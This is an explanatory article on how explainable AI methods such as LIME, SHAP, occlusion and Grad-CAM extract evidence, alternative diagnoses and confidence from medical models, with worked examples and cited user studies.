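# How explainable AI methods extract supporting evidence, alternative diagnoses and confidence from a model, and how well they serve non-specialists

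## What must an explanation of an AI diagnosis contain?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people. Medicine is one of its main applications, because AI systems now interpret scans, skin photographs and patient records, and a wrong diagnosis can be fatal. XAI methods may produce ranked lists of symptoms, coloured overlays on an X-ray, percentages or prose. Which of these are useful depends on what a person facing a diagnosis wants to know.

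Suppose a clinic photographs a dark spot on a patient's arm, and a nurse tells the patient only that the AI diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The patient still needs to know why the model made that diagnosis, what else the spot could be, and how confident the model is. An explanation must therefore contain supporting evidence (the parts of the input that moved the model towards its prediction), alternative diagnoses and a statement of confidence. Each of these gives the patient something to act on. For example, a patient who learns that a pen mark beside the spot weighed heavily in the prediction can object to it, and one who learns that a harmless mole was a close second can ask which test would tell the two apart.

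### From a photograph to a probability

A diagnostic model works on features, which are individual pieces of information in its input, such as a patient's age, a blood value or the brightness of one pixel. A classifier is a model that uses features to compute one score for each diagnosis on a fixed list, then converts these scores into probabilities.

In an invented example with two features, the spot is 8 millimetres wide and has changed recently. The classifier adds 0.1 to the melanoma score for every millimetre and 1.2 for a recent change, giving 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0. Similar sums give an ordinary mole a score of 1.0 and a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless wart-like growth, a score of 0. To turn the scores into probabilities, the classifier raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total of 11.11. The probabilities are 66.5%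 for melanoma, 24.5% for the mole and 9% for the keratosis.

The nurse's message included only the top diagnosis, but the calculation also contained the raw material for explaining the evidence, the alternatives and the confidence. Recent change counted for more than width, a mole was the main alternative, and the top diagnosis had a probability of about two in three. Whether to trust that probability depends on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies.

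Most current systems are far harder to interpret. A neural network for skin photographs passes hundreds of thousands of pixel values through millions of learned weights, few of which correspond to anything a dermatologist would name. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Because its diagnosis is text, it has no ready-made list of probabilities for diseases. If a user asks for reasons, it can write them the same way.

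### Four distinctions

Some models are readable by design, such as the two-feature classifier, whose sum anybody can check. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, give decision trees and Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities) as the familiar medical examples. For other models, developers use post-hoc methods, which compute an explanation after training. Many of these methods are forms of feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. Two widely used methods are LIME, which alters the input repeatedly and records which alterations change the prediction most, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features.

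An explanation can also cover one case or the whole model. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms "local" and "global" for these. A local explanation accounts for an individual output, such as the melanoma result that the patient with the spot is asking about. A global explanation describes how the model works in general, including when it tends to fail.

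A faithful explanation accurately describes what the model used, while a plausible one convinces the person who hears it and may not be faithful. Liedeker and colleagues, for example, filled a sentence template with the two features that LIME ranked highest for each diagnosis. Where medical experts had not marked those features as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers substituted lower-ranked features that the experts had marked. The resulting sentence made better medical sense, but it could omit the feature that LIME had ranked first, and a physician reading it could not tell.

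What an explanation conveys (its content) is separate from how it appears (its format), such as a chart, heatmap, text, number or dialogue. *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, by Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, treats extracting an explanation from a model and presenting it to users as separate but intertwined challenges, and notes that presentation has received limited attention. *Framework for Classifying Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Algorithms in Clinical Medicine*, by Gniadek, Kang and colleagues (2023), also classifies content and format separately. It sorts the content of clinical explanations into statistical confidence, resemblance to groups of past patients, and links to known disease mechanisms.

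### A regulator's worked example

*Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), shows what the content and format of an explanation for a patient might look like. In the example, a healthcare organisation uses a neural network that flags an area of an MRI scan as cancerous and attaches a percentage. Because the network is opaque, its designers add mapping tools that highlight the regions of the image most indicative of a malignant tumour.

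The radiologist passes the highlighted scan and the system's performance figures to the oncologist and the rest of the team. The doctors then show the patient the scan with the flagged areas marked. They also weigh the system's uncertainty figures against the other clinical evidence and indicate how confident they are in the result, so the patient receives the doctors' judgement rather than the system's percentage.

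Under the plan, a clinician first explains face to face the reasoning behind the result, its effect on the patient, who is responsible for it, and how safe and accurate the system is. The patient then receives details about training data and fairness on paper, by email or in an app. The plan covers supporting evidence and confidence thoroughly, but it doesn't include telling the patient what else the highlighted area might be.

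### What clinicians ask for

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians in which 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, and 64% agreed strongly. This shows that physicians want explanations, but doesn't establish what those explanations should contain.

The review by Liu and colleagues is the broadest source on what an explanation should contain. They screened 11,888 records and kept 22 studies of health professionals, 16 of which dealt with explainability. The professionals cared most about local explanations, especially which features the model used and how much each counted (11 studies), how certain the output was, and whether the system could point to similar past cases. Similar cases are arguably another form of supporting evidence. Most of the 22 studies were qualitative,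 so the number of studies that mention a wish is weak evidence of how widely doctors share it. Some clinicians wanted the reasoning when an output surprised them but did not want to check every result.

That list of three omits alternative diagnoses, but one of the studies under review includes them. *Human-centered XAI* (Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of only six paediatricians about what a diagnostic system should tell them. The key elements were the evidence used, data for and against the diagnosis, certainty, missing information, alternative diagnoses and the system's past performance. The study also warns that too much detail might encourage over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong.

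The way doctors explain their own conclusions provides better support for including alternative diagnoses. Liedeker and colleagues gave eight physicians ten real cases of sudden loss of consciousness, in which the possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, a faint (syncope) and a psychogenic non-epileptic seizure. Before seeing any AI explanation, each physician named a diagnosis and justified it. The most common justification was that the case was typical of the disease, the second most common was excluding the other diagnoses, and the third was listing symptoms. Physicians often combined these, for example by citing a typical history with nothing to suggest another diagnosis.

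The same physicians then rated explanations that the researchers had generated from a model. The exclusion type, which said roughly "because of these two findings, diagnosis Y can most likely be ruled out", scored low. Sentences that named two supporting features did better on comprehensibility and plausibility. Doctors may still want explanations to address alternatives, since they had just done so unprompted, and a fixed two-feature sentence is much simpler than the explanations they give themselves. Most would not have used any of the generated explanations with a colleague. One reason they gave in interviews was that they weren't told how uncertain the prediction was or how reliable the explanation was.

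### What patients ask for

There is less evidence about patients, and some of it comes from other people. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a widely used "question bank" that expresses explanation needs as questions a user might ask an AI system. They built it partly from interviews with 20 design practitioners. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used the bank to study actual users. Clinicians are not a reliable guide to what patients want either. Those interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* were ambivalent about whether patients would prefer explainable AI, and one reported that explaining things mostly made patients more anxious.

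When researchers have asked patients what they want to know, the answers have only partly matched the three questions. For *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025) ran online focus groups with 42 people in the United States. Participants wanted to know who made a tool, how accurate it was, whether its tests had included people like them, who supervised it and how it would affect their care. Most of these questions are about the system rather than a single result. But 31 of the 42 (73.8%) thought it important that their provider explain how they had reached a decision from an AI result. A caregiver quoted in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* said, "You've got to show me how and why you came up with this."

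People may also want explanations they don't think to ask for. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, studied an online tool that estimates the chance of a live birth after fertility treatment. They surveyed 11 people with experience of IVF. Unprompted, nobody asked about the model's reasoning and only one person mentioned accuracy. When given a list of questions, six chose the one about reasoning and eight chose questions about performance or data.

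In four years of feedback from the tool's users, the most common theme apart from display problems was why the tool left out a condition the patient considered decisive. One woman with severe endometriosis assumed that her real chances were lower than the tool's figure. The developers had data on endometriosis but left it out because it did not significantly predict live birth, and the tool did not display this. The standard methods do not cover such omissions. Feature attribution, for example, assigns numbers only to features the model uses. The survey was very small, and the tool predicts an outcome rather than diagnosing a disease. Still, a patient with a suspected melanoma could easily ask the same question about a family history that the classifier never received.

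Studies disagree on how much patients value explanation against accuracy. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries. Of those who answered the relevant question, 70.2% preferred an accurate AI with a comprehensible decision path to a more accurate one without. In *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (Karger, 2026), 34 German patients in focus groups split about evenly on whether an opaque system is acceptable if it performs better. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a dermatology survey in which patients gave explainability more weight than accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%) and a British citizens' jury study in which 86–92% chose accuracy for healthcare.

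Wording probably accounts for some of this. In the multinational survey, even the explainable option had "a high degree of accuracy", so the loss of accuracy looked small, and the survey never quantified it. Its respondents were also a convenience sample from hospital departments. None of this work provides much evidence about alternative diagnoses, so the case for including them rests mainly on how doctors reason.

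### Which methods yield which content

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) matches the categories of the question bank with example methods and describes what each method returns. The patient's three questions can be matched with methods in the same way, along with the access to the model that each method needs. Some methods need only the model's outputs, so anyone who can submit inputs and read the results can use them. Others need the model's internals, such as its weights or the intermediate values it computes, which a commercial supplier may not disclose.

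| Content | Method family | Access needed | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting evidence | Feature attribution by altering the input (LIME, SHAP) | Outputs only, for many altered inputs | A positive or negative number for each feature |
| Supporting evidence | Heatmaps computed inside an image model (saliency and class activation maps) | Internals | An overlay marking influential regions |
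| Supporting evidence | Retrieval of similar cases | Usually internals, plus a store of past cases | Past patients with known diagnoses |
| Supporting evidence | A language model's stated reasons | Outputs only | Prose or a list of findings |
| Alternative diagnoses | Ranked list | Outputs only | Several diagnoses in order, sometimes with probabilities |
| Alternative diagnoses | Contrastive explanation | Outputs only or internals, depending on the method | Reasons for one diagnosis rather than a named other |
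| Alternative diagnoses | Counterfactual explanation | Outputs only; internals can speed up the search | A changed input that would receive a different diagnosis |
| Confidence | Calibrated probability | Output scores, plus cases with known diagnoses | A percentage |
| Confidence | Verbalised confidence, written by a language model on request | Outputs only | A percentage or a phrase such as "fairly certain" |
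| Confidence | Agreement across repeated answers | Outputs only | The share of answers that name the same diagnosis |
| Alternatives and confidence | Prediction set | Output scores, plus cases with known diagnoses | A list built to contain the true diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 90% |

Some explanations fit more than one row. For example, a counterfactual for the spot on the arm might be the same spot without the recent change, which the model now classifies as a mole. This gives an alternative diagnosis and also shows which finding kept the model from choosing it.

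## Which features of a patient's record drove the prediction?

A diagnostic model usually receives a patient's record as one row of a table, with columns for features such as age, blood values and symptoms. Three common feature attribution methods, occlusion, SHAP and LIME, all extract supporting evidence by altering the record, running the model again and comparing the outputs. They can still produce quite different numbers for the same patient.

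### Three ways to divide up a risk

Suppose a model estimates the risk of a disease from two symptoms. The risk is 1% with neither symptom, 5% with symptom A alone, 3% with symptom B alone and 20% with both. For a patient with both, an explanation has to account for the 19 percentage points between 1% and 20%. The person with neither symptom is the baseline, which provides the reference values that a method substitutes for the patient's own to measure how much those contribute.

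Symptom A alone adds 4 points and symptom B alone adds 2. The other 13 points appear only when the two symptoms occur together, and explanation methods differ in how they assign those points.

Occlusion resets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the rest unchanged and records the difference. With f for the model and x for the patient's record, the formula is

$$\text{occlusion}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ at its baseline value})$$

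Removing A lowers the risk from 20% to 3%, so A gets 17 points. Removing B lowers it to 5%, so B gets 15. The values sum to 32 because occlusion counts the 13 shared points twice. With other models, it can undercount. If either symptom alone were enough to raise the risk to 20%, removing only one would change nothing. Both would score zero, and the patient would see no evidence for the 20% risk.

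Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. If A comes first, it raises the risk from 1% to 5%, a gain of 4 points. If it comes second, it raises the risk from 3% to 20%, a gain of 17. The average is 10.5. For B the gains are 2 and 15, which average 8.5. The two values sum to exactly 19, because SHAP splits the 13 shared points equally. The general formula is

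$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

F is the set of all features, S is any set of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S have the patient's values. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, it is always one half.

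Feature attributions can sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, a property with several names, including additivity, completeness and local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values combine this property with two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

Occlusion needs one run of the model per feature, plus one for the unaltered record. Exact SHAP needs every combination of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each feature added. Fifteen features have 32,768 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm is fast for every model. Most software therefore estimates the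 values from a sample of combinations. Models built from decision trees are an exception. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) explains that a version of SHAP called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model around one case. It makes many randomly altered copies of the record, gets a prediction for each and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to those predictions, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

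$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where z is an altered copy, π is the weight for closeness to the patient's record and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop.

With two symptoms, the record has only four possible versions. If removing each symptom divides a copy's weight by four, the best fit gives A 14.4 points and B 12.4. It also puts the patient's own risk at 19.5% and the symptom-free person's at minus 7.3%, so it describes the model well only near the patient. The points given to each symptom depend on the weights chosen. Equal weights for all four versions give the same values as SHAP, and the results approach those of occlusion as the weight of distant copies approaches zero. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's weights rested on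 rules of thumb. Their Kernel SHAP method keeps LIME's fitting procedure but chooses weights that make it produce Shapley values.

| Method | Symptom A | Symptom B | Sum | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 17 | 15 | 32 | One per feature, plus one |
| SHAP | 10.5 | 8.5 | 19 | Doubles with each feature if exact; fewer with sampling |
| LIME (weight falls to a quarter per removed symptom) | 14.4 | 12.4 | 26.8 | Often thousands |

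### A patient with a 31.90% risk

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) applied occlusion and SHAP to QCancer, a regression tool that estimates cancer risk from details a family doctor would record. One of the paper's fictitious patients, Joyce Acorn, is 65 and smokes 20 cigarettes a day. She has had indigestion for a month, finds it increasingly hard to swallow and has lost her appetite. QCancer estimates her risk of gastro-oesophageal (stomach or gullet) cancer at 31.90%. The baseline is a healthy 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has a body mass index of 25.

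The table lists the occlusion values the researchers displayed. Subtracting a value from 31.90 gives the risk QCancer would predict if only that feature changed.

| Joyce's record | Baseline | Occlusion value (points) | Risk after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | None | +30.793 | 1.1% |
| Age 65 | 40 | +28.743 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | None | +22.111 | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoker | Non-smoker | +17.675 | 14.2% |
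| Loss of appetite | None | +11.287 | 20.6% |
| BMI 30.64 | 25 | −2.164 | 34.1% |

The six values sum to about 108 points, more than three times Joyce's entire risk. The other nine features score zero because their values in her record match the baseline. The total exceeds her risk for the same reason as in the two-symptom case: her risk is high because several findings occur together. Resetting either her age or her difficulty swallowing removes about nine-tenths or more of that risk, so occlusion counts most of the same risk under both. SHAP values for Joyce would sum to 31.90 minus the baseline woman's risk, so their total could not exceed 31.90.

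Each occlusion value still correctly measures how much the predicted risk would fall without one feature. This can be useful: without difficulty swallowing, Joyce's risk would fall from 31.90% to 1.1%, below the 3% threshold that official guidance in England uses for referring patients with suspected cancer. But the text for users said "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%", which is easy to misread. A patient might think the symptom accounts for 30.793 of the 31.90 points, leaving about one point for everything else, although the next line gives age nearly 29. Or she might read the figure as a relative increase, from about 24% to 32%. She might also add the values for swallowing and indigestion and expect her risk to fall by 53 points without both symptoms, which is more than her entire predicted risk. In the study's tests, members of the public did not reliably do better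 than chance at picking the correct meaning of the percentages.

SHAP avoids the problem with the total, but its individual values are harder to put into words. The text above the SHAP chart described each percentage as an indicative importance "aggregated over various combinations of values for other features". Rago and colleagues did not test a SHAP explanation in sentences because they could not see how to write one that was both accurate and manageable. Dwiyanti and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain SHAP charts, but it sometimes confused the average prediction for everyone with the prediction for the patient, so they had to add definitions to the prompt.

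### Evidence for and against, compared with whom?

Explanations usually present positive values as evidence for a diagnosis and negative values as evidence against it. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can check such a list against medical knowledge and reject a prediction that relies on an irrelevant feature.

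But the sign of a value depends on the baseline. Joyce has not lost weight or vomited blood, and a doctor might well count both facts against cancer. They score zero in her explanation because the baseline woman has neither problem. If the baseline were an average over patients with stomach complaints, some of whom had lost weight, the absence of weight loss could get a negative value. In the two-symptom case, if the baseline person already had B, A would get all 17 points of the rise in risk from 3% to 20%, and B would get none.

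An average over patients can also be a misleading baseline. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, used SHAP to explain a heart disease model's prediction for one patient. The type of chest pain lowered the predicted risk by 15 percentage points, a feature of the heart tracing raised it by 14, and with all features counted the prediction was about 19 points below average. The researchers also describe this as a 36% lower risk, which implies an average of about 53% and a prediction for this patient of about one in three. The patient would thus see mostly reassuring evidence despite a one-in-three risk of heart disease, because the other people in the dataset were so likely to be ill.

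*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method makes such assumptions and proposes a checklist for reporting them. Reporting them helps specialists, but a patient also needs the comparison in plain words, such as "compared with a healthy woman of 40". An attribution is still not evidence in the statistical sense. Weight of evidence measures that by comparing how probable a finding is under two diagnoses.

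The choice of what replaces an absent feature also affects how people react to an explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in this choice. In 3,735 case reviews, mostly of financial risks, 37 participants tended to find explanations with an all-zero baseline confusing, and found them clearer when the replacement values came independently from other records. Several versions made participants more confident, but none made their decisions more accurate.

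### When features overlap

Medical features are often correlated. Blood pressure rises with age, for example, and several blood tests may reflect the same liver damage. This makes it hard to define what the model would predict without one of these features.

Suppose a model gives a 20% risk to anyone with symptom A and 1% to everyone else, and does not use symptom B. In the clinic's records, the two symptoms always occur together, in half of the patients. The average prediction is 10.5%, so a patient with both symptoms is 9.5 percentage points above average, and SHAP divides that difference between the symptoms. Interventional SHAP fills in the features it treats as unknown with values from randomly chosen patients. It gives A all 9.5 points and B none, which is faithful to the model, but it has to run the model on patients with B and without A, a combination that never occurs in the records.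 Conditional SHAP fills in only values that fit the known ones. Because each symptom implies the other, each gets 4.75 points, and B appears as evidence although the model does not use it.

Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions of SHAP agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, then suggested assuming independence to make it easier to compute. A user who sees only the word "SHAP" can't tell which version produced the numbers. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, which predicts calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, rightly cautions that correlated predictors in its ranking may share information, so their individual values don't establish independent effects.

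A feature can even get credit without being related to the disease. Suppose a blood marker rises both with a disease and after exercise. A good model would give a high reading less weight if the patient had recently exercised, so exercise could get a negative value and look like evidence against the disease, although people who exercise are no less likely to have it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) analyses such cases and proposes a version of Shapley values that accounts for the causal structure, which must be known first.

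Correlation between features also makes their rankings unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and place every feature in order. If two features are interchangeable, retraining the model with a different random seed can reverse their order half the time. They found instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP values and reporting ties where the order isn't reliable. The theorem concerns each feature's importance across a whole model, so it applies only indirectly to one patient's explanation, but it is a good reason not to tell a patient that one of two correlated blood tests mattered more.

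Another remedy is to score overlapping features together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes a neural network that assigns contributions to groups instead. In the two-symptom case, a group explanation would be "Together, these symptoms raise your risk from 1% to 20%", which is true, easy to understand, and needs no rule for splitting the 13 shared points.

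### Do the methods agree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work, and 21 said they often saw methods disagree about the same prediction. They expected the methods to give the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, but accepted different numbers because the methods use different scales.

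The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on data about criminal defendants, loans, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that used seven features of each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 features, and more still on the news articles. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). None of the data was medical, but patient records often have at least as many features as the loan data.

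In a separate survey, the researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods. In 86% of the responses about resolving such conflicts, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. A patient who sees only one chart would not know there was a conflict.

The methods give symptom A different values (17, 14.4 and 10.5) because they measure different things. Each value is correct by its method's definition, and Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes little sense to ask which method is right. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't cover differences caused by chance or by how a developer prepares the data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested what happens when numerical features are sorted into bands, as when a record gives an age group instead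 of an exact age. With three bands of equal width, SHAP values typically shifted by about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the list, even where the prediction barely changed. With five or more bands, LIME's changes were no larger than the differences between two runs on the same case. The top features stayed in place throughout, which supports showing patients only a few leading features, without decimal places.

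Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree on which features drove its predictions, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This would spare users conflicting charts, but the methods could agree and still be wrong.

### What an attribution cannot reveal about the model

A large positive SHAP value doesn't generally mean that the predicted risk would fall if the feature were lower, though it is natural to read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this limitation applies to every method that is complete (its values sum to the difference from the baseline) and linear (when a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the value it would have on its own). For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user who relies on such values alone may do no better than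 random guessing at how the prediction responds to a change in a feature.

Suppose a model uses only age, predicts a 20% risk for a patient of 65 and averages 10% over all patients. SHAP values must add up to the difference between a patient's prediction and the average, so the value for age is +10 points. It would be +10 whether the predicted risk was rising, falling or flat with age at 65. A value of zero is just as ambiguous. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival, an inference their theorem shows to be unsafe.

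The proof concerns the worst case, so the researchers also ran experiments on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether the attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients (which adds up the model's response along a path from the baseline to the case) were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and the gradient (the model's slope at the case) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they also failed in many tests.

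The exceptions are linear models, whose behaviour all of these methods recover exactly, and very small changes to the features, for which the gradient is reliable. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the model enough times to answer it. They calculate that for a model with ten features and an output that can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which the model is sensitive to the features, without false alarms.

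Occlusion makes one specific change and measures the result, so Joyce's 30.793 is the amount by which QCancer's estimate would fall if she had no difficulty swallowing. SHAP's values add up correctly, but they don't give her that amount.

### Evidence about the model or about the disease?

Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes only what the model does. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a model that learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. These patients did well because doctors treated them aggressively. A faithful explanation would have listed asthma as evidence against complications, which would have been correct about the model but dangerous to use as medical advice.

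Joyce's list can be misread in similar ways. Indigestion adds 22 points, but an antacid would not reduce her chance of having cancer. Smoking adds nearly 18, but that figure compares her with a non-smoker and is not an estimate of what would happen if she quit. Her high BMI lowers the estimate slightly, but that does not mean gaining weight would lower her risk. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a paper on predicting live births after fertility treatment, also cautions that a high SHAP value for embryo quality or the woman's age is not evidence that changing that feature would change the outcome.

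*Feature salience* (2026) goes further and argues that common goals of explanation, such as detecting when a model relies on a misleading shortcut, require causal knowledge that attribution methods cannot provide. This is partly too strict for diagnosis, because a symptom can be good evidence of a disease without causing it. Difficulty swallowing, for example, may result from a tumour and still be a sound reason to look for one. The mistake is to assume that changing a feature would treat or prevent the disease because the feature is evidence of it.

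### Models that need no separate explanation

Using a model that people can read directly avoids many of these problems. Padmanabhan and colleagues list linear and logistic regression, decision trees and rule lists as examples, and compare them to the scoring systems that clinicians already use. In a linear model, each feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. Occlusion gives the same number if both methods use that average as the baseline.

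Logistic regression also has this property, but in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. It adds up contributions to the log-odds and then converts the total into a percentage. Much of the double counting in percentages comes from that conversion. In the two-symptom case, the occlusion values add up to 68% more than the total when measured in percentage points, but only 14% more in log-odds. In a plain logistic regression, they would match the log-odds total exactly. But few patients could interpret a contribution of "2.1 log-odds".

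Developers often prefer complex models because they can be more accurate. Readable models can still divide credit arbitrarily among correlated features, and a regression trained on the asthma data could learn the same misleading association, although a clinician reading its weights would have a better chance of noticing it. A readable formula also doesn't guarantee a helpful explanation. QCancer is a regression tool, and Rago and colleagues describe an earlier study that gave family doctors a chart of each feature's relative weight, based on the tool's coefficients. They report that the doctors did not trust or use its advice any more than before.

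## What evidence can be drawn from medical images?

The columns of a patient's record have names, so a patient can at least see that an attribution refers to swallowing or smoking. An attribution to a single pixel in a photograph has no such meaning, so explanations of image classifiers use larger units: highlighted regions, similar past cases, named findings such as an irregular border, or a box around the suspicious area with a written report. Highlighted regions are the most common. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found explanation methods in 47 of 127 studies. Of those 47, 31 used a heatmap method called Grad-CAM and only two used similar cases.

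### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed the method for convolutional neural networks, which detect small patterns in an image and combine them, layer by layer, into larger ones. The last of these layers produces a stack of feature maps. Each is a coarse grid of numbers recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM measures how much the score for a diagnosis depends on each map, then adds the maps together in those proportions:

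$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Here y is the score for diagnosis c, A is feature map k, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The gradient inside the first sum is how fast the score changes as one cell's value increases. Its average over all cells is the map's weight, α. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, and L is the heatmap.

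Suppose a network for the spot on the arm has only two feature maps, each with four cells. The first responds to dark blotches and the second to an even brown colour. For the melanoma score, the gradients in the first map are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so its weight is their average, 0.5. The second map's weight is −0.4. For the ordinary mole score, the two maps' weights are −0.3 and 0.6.

| Part of the photograph | Dark blotches | Even brown colour | Melanoma heatmap | Mole heatmap |
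|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 (from −1.2) |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | 0 (from −1.2) | 1.8 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 0 (from −0.8) | 1.2 |

The melanoma heatmap highlights the top left of the spot, and the mole heatmap highlights the bottom. A patient who sees only the melanoma heatmap cannot tell that the lower half counted against melanoma, because ReLU has removed that evidence from the map.

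In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, each cell covers a square about 143 pixels wide. Software enlarges and smooths the grid to fit the image, which makes it look more precise than it is.

A heatmap shows which region of an image influenced the model's output, but not which feature of that region did. If one edge of a skin spot is highlighted, the model may have responded to an irregular border, a colour or a ruler lying beside the spot. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, point out that this invites confirmation bias. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted area will assume that the model used it. A patient can't identify such features and can only see whether the highlighted area is on the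 spot.

A heatmap can still help when the model has learned a crude shortcut. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes how chest X-ray classifiers can learn to read the hospital code stamped in the corner of the image, and anyone could object to a heatmap that highlights that corner. Other shortcuts are harder to notice. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) mentions models that detected a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. The drain sits in the affected part of the chest, so the heatmap could look right. Even specialists cannot see some cues. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, which clinicians generally cannot.

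### Does the heatmap depend on what the model learned?

A heatmap that describes a model should change when the model's weights are randomized. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using photographs of objects, clothing and handwritten digits. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and measured how closely the new maps resembled the originals. Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients to produce a sharper picture, gave the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also gave the same maps.

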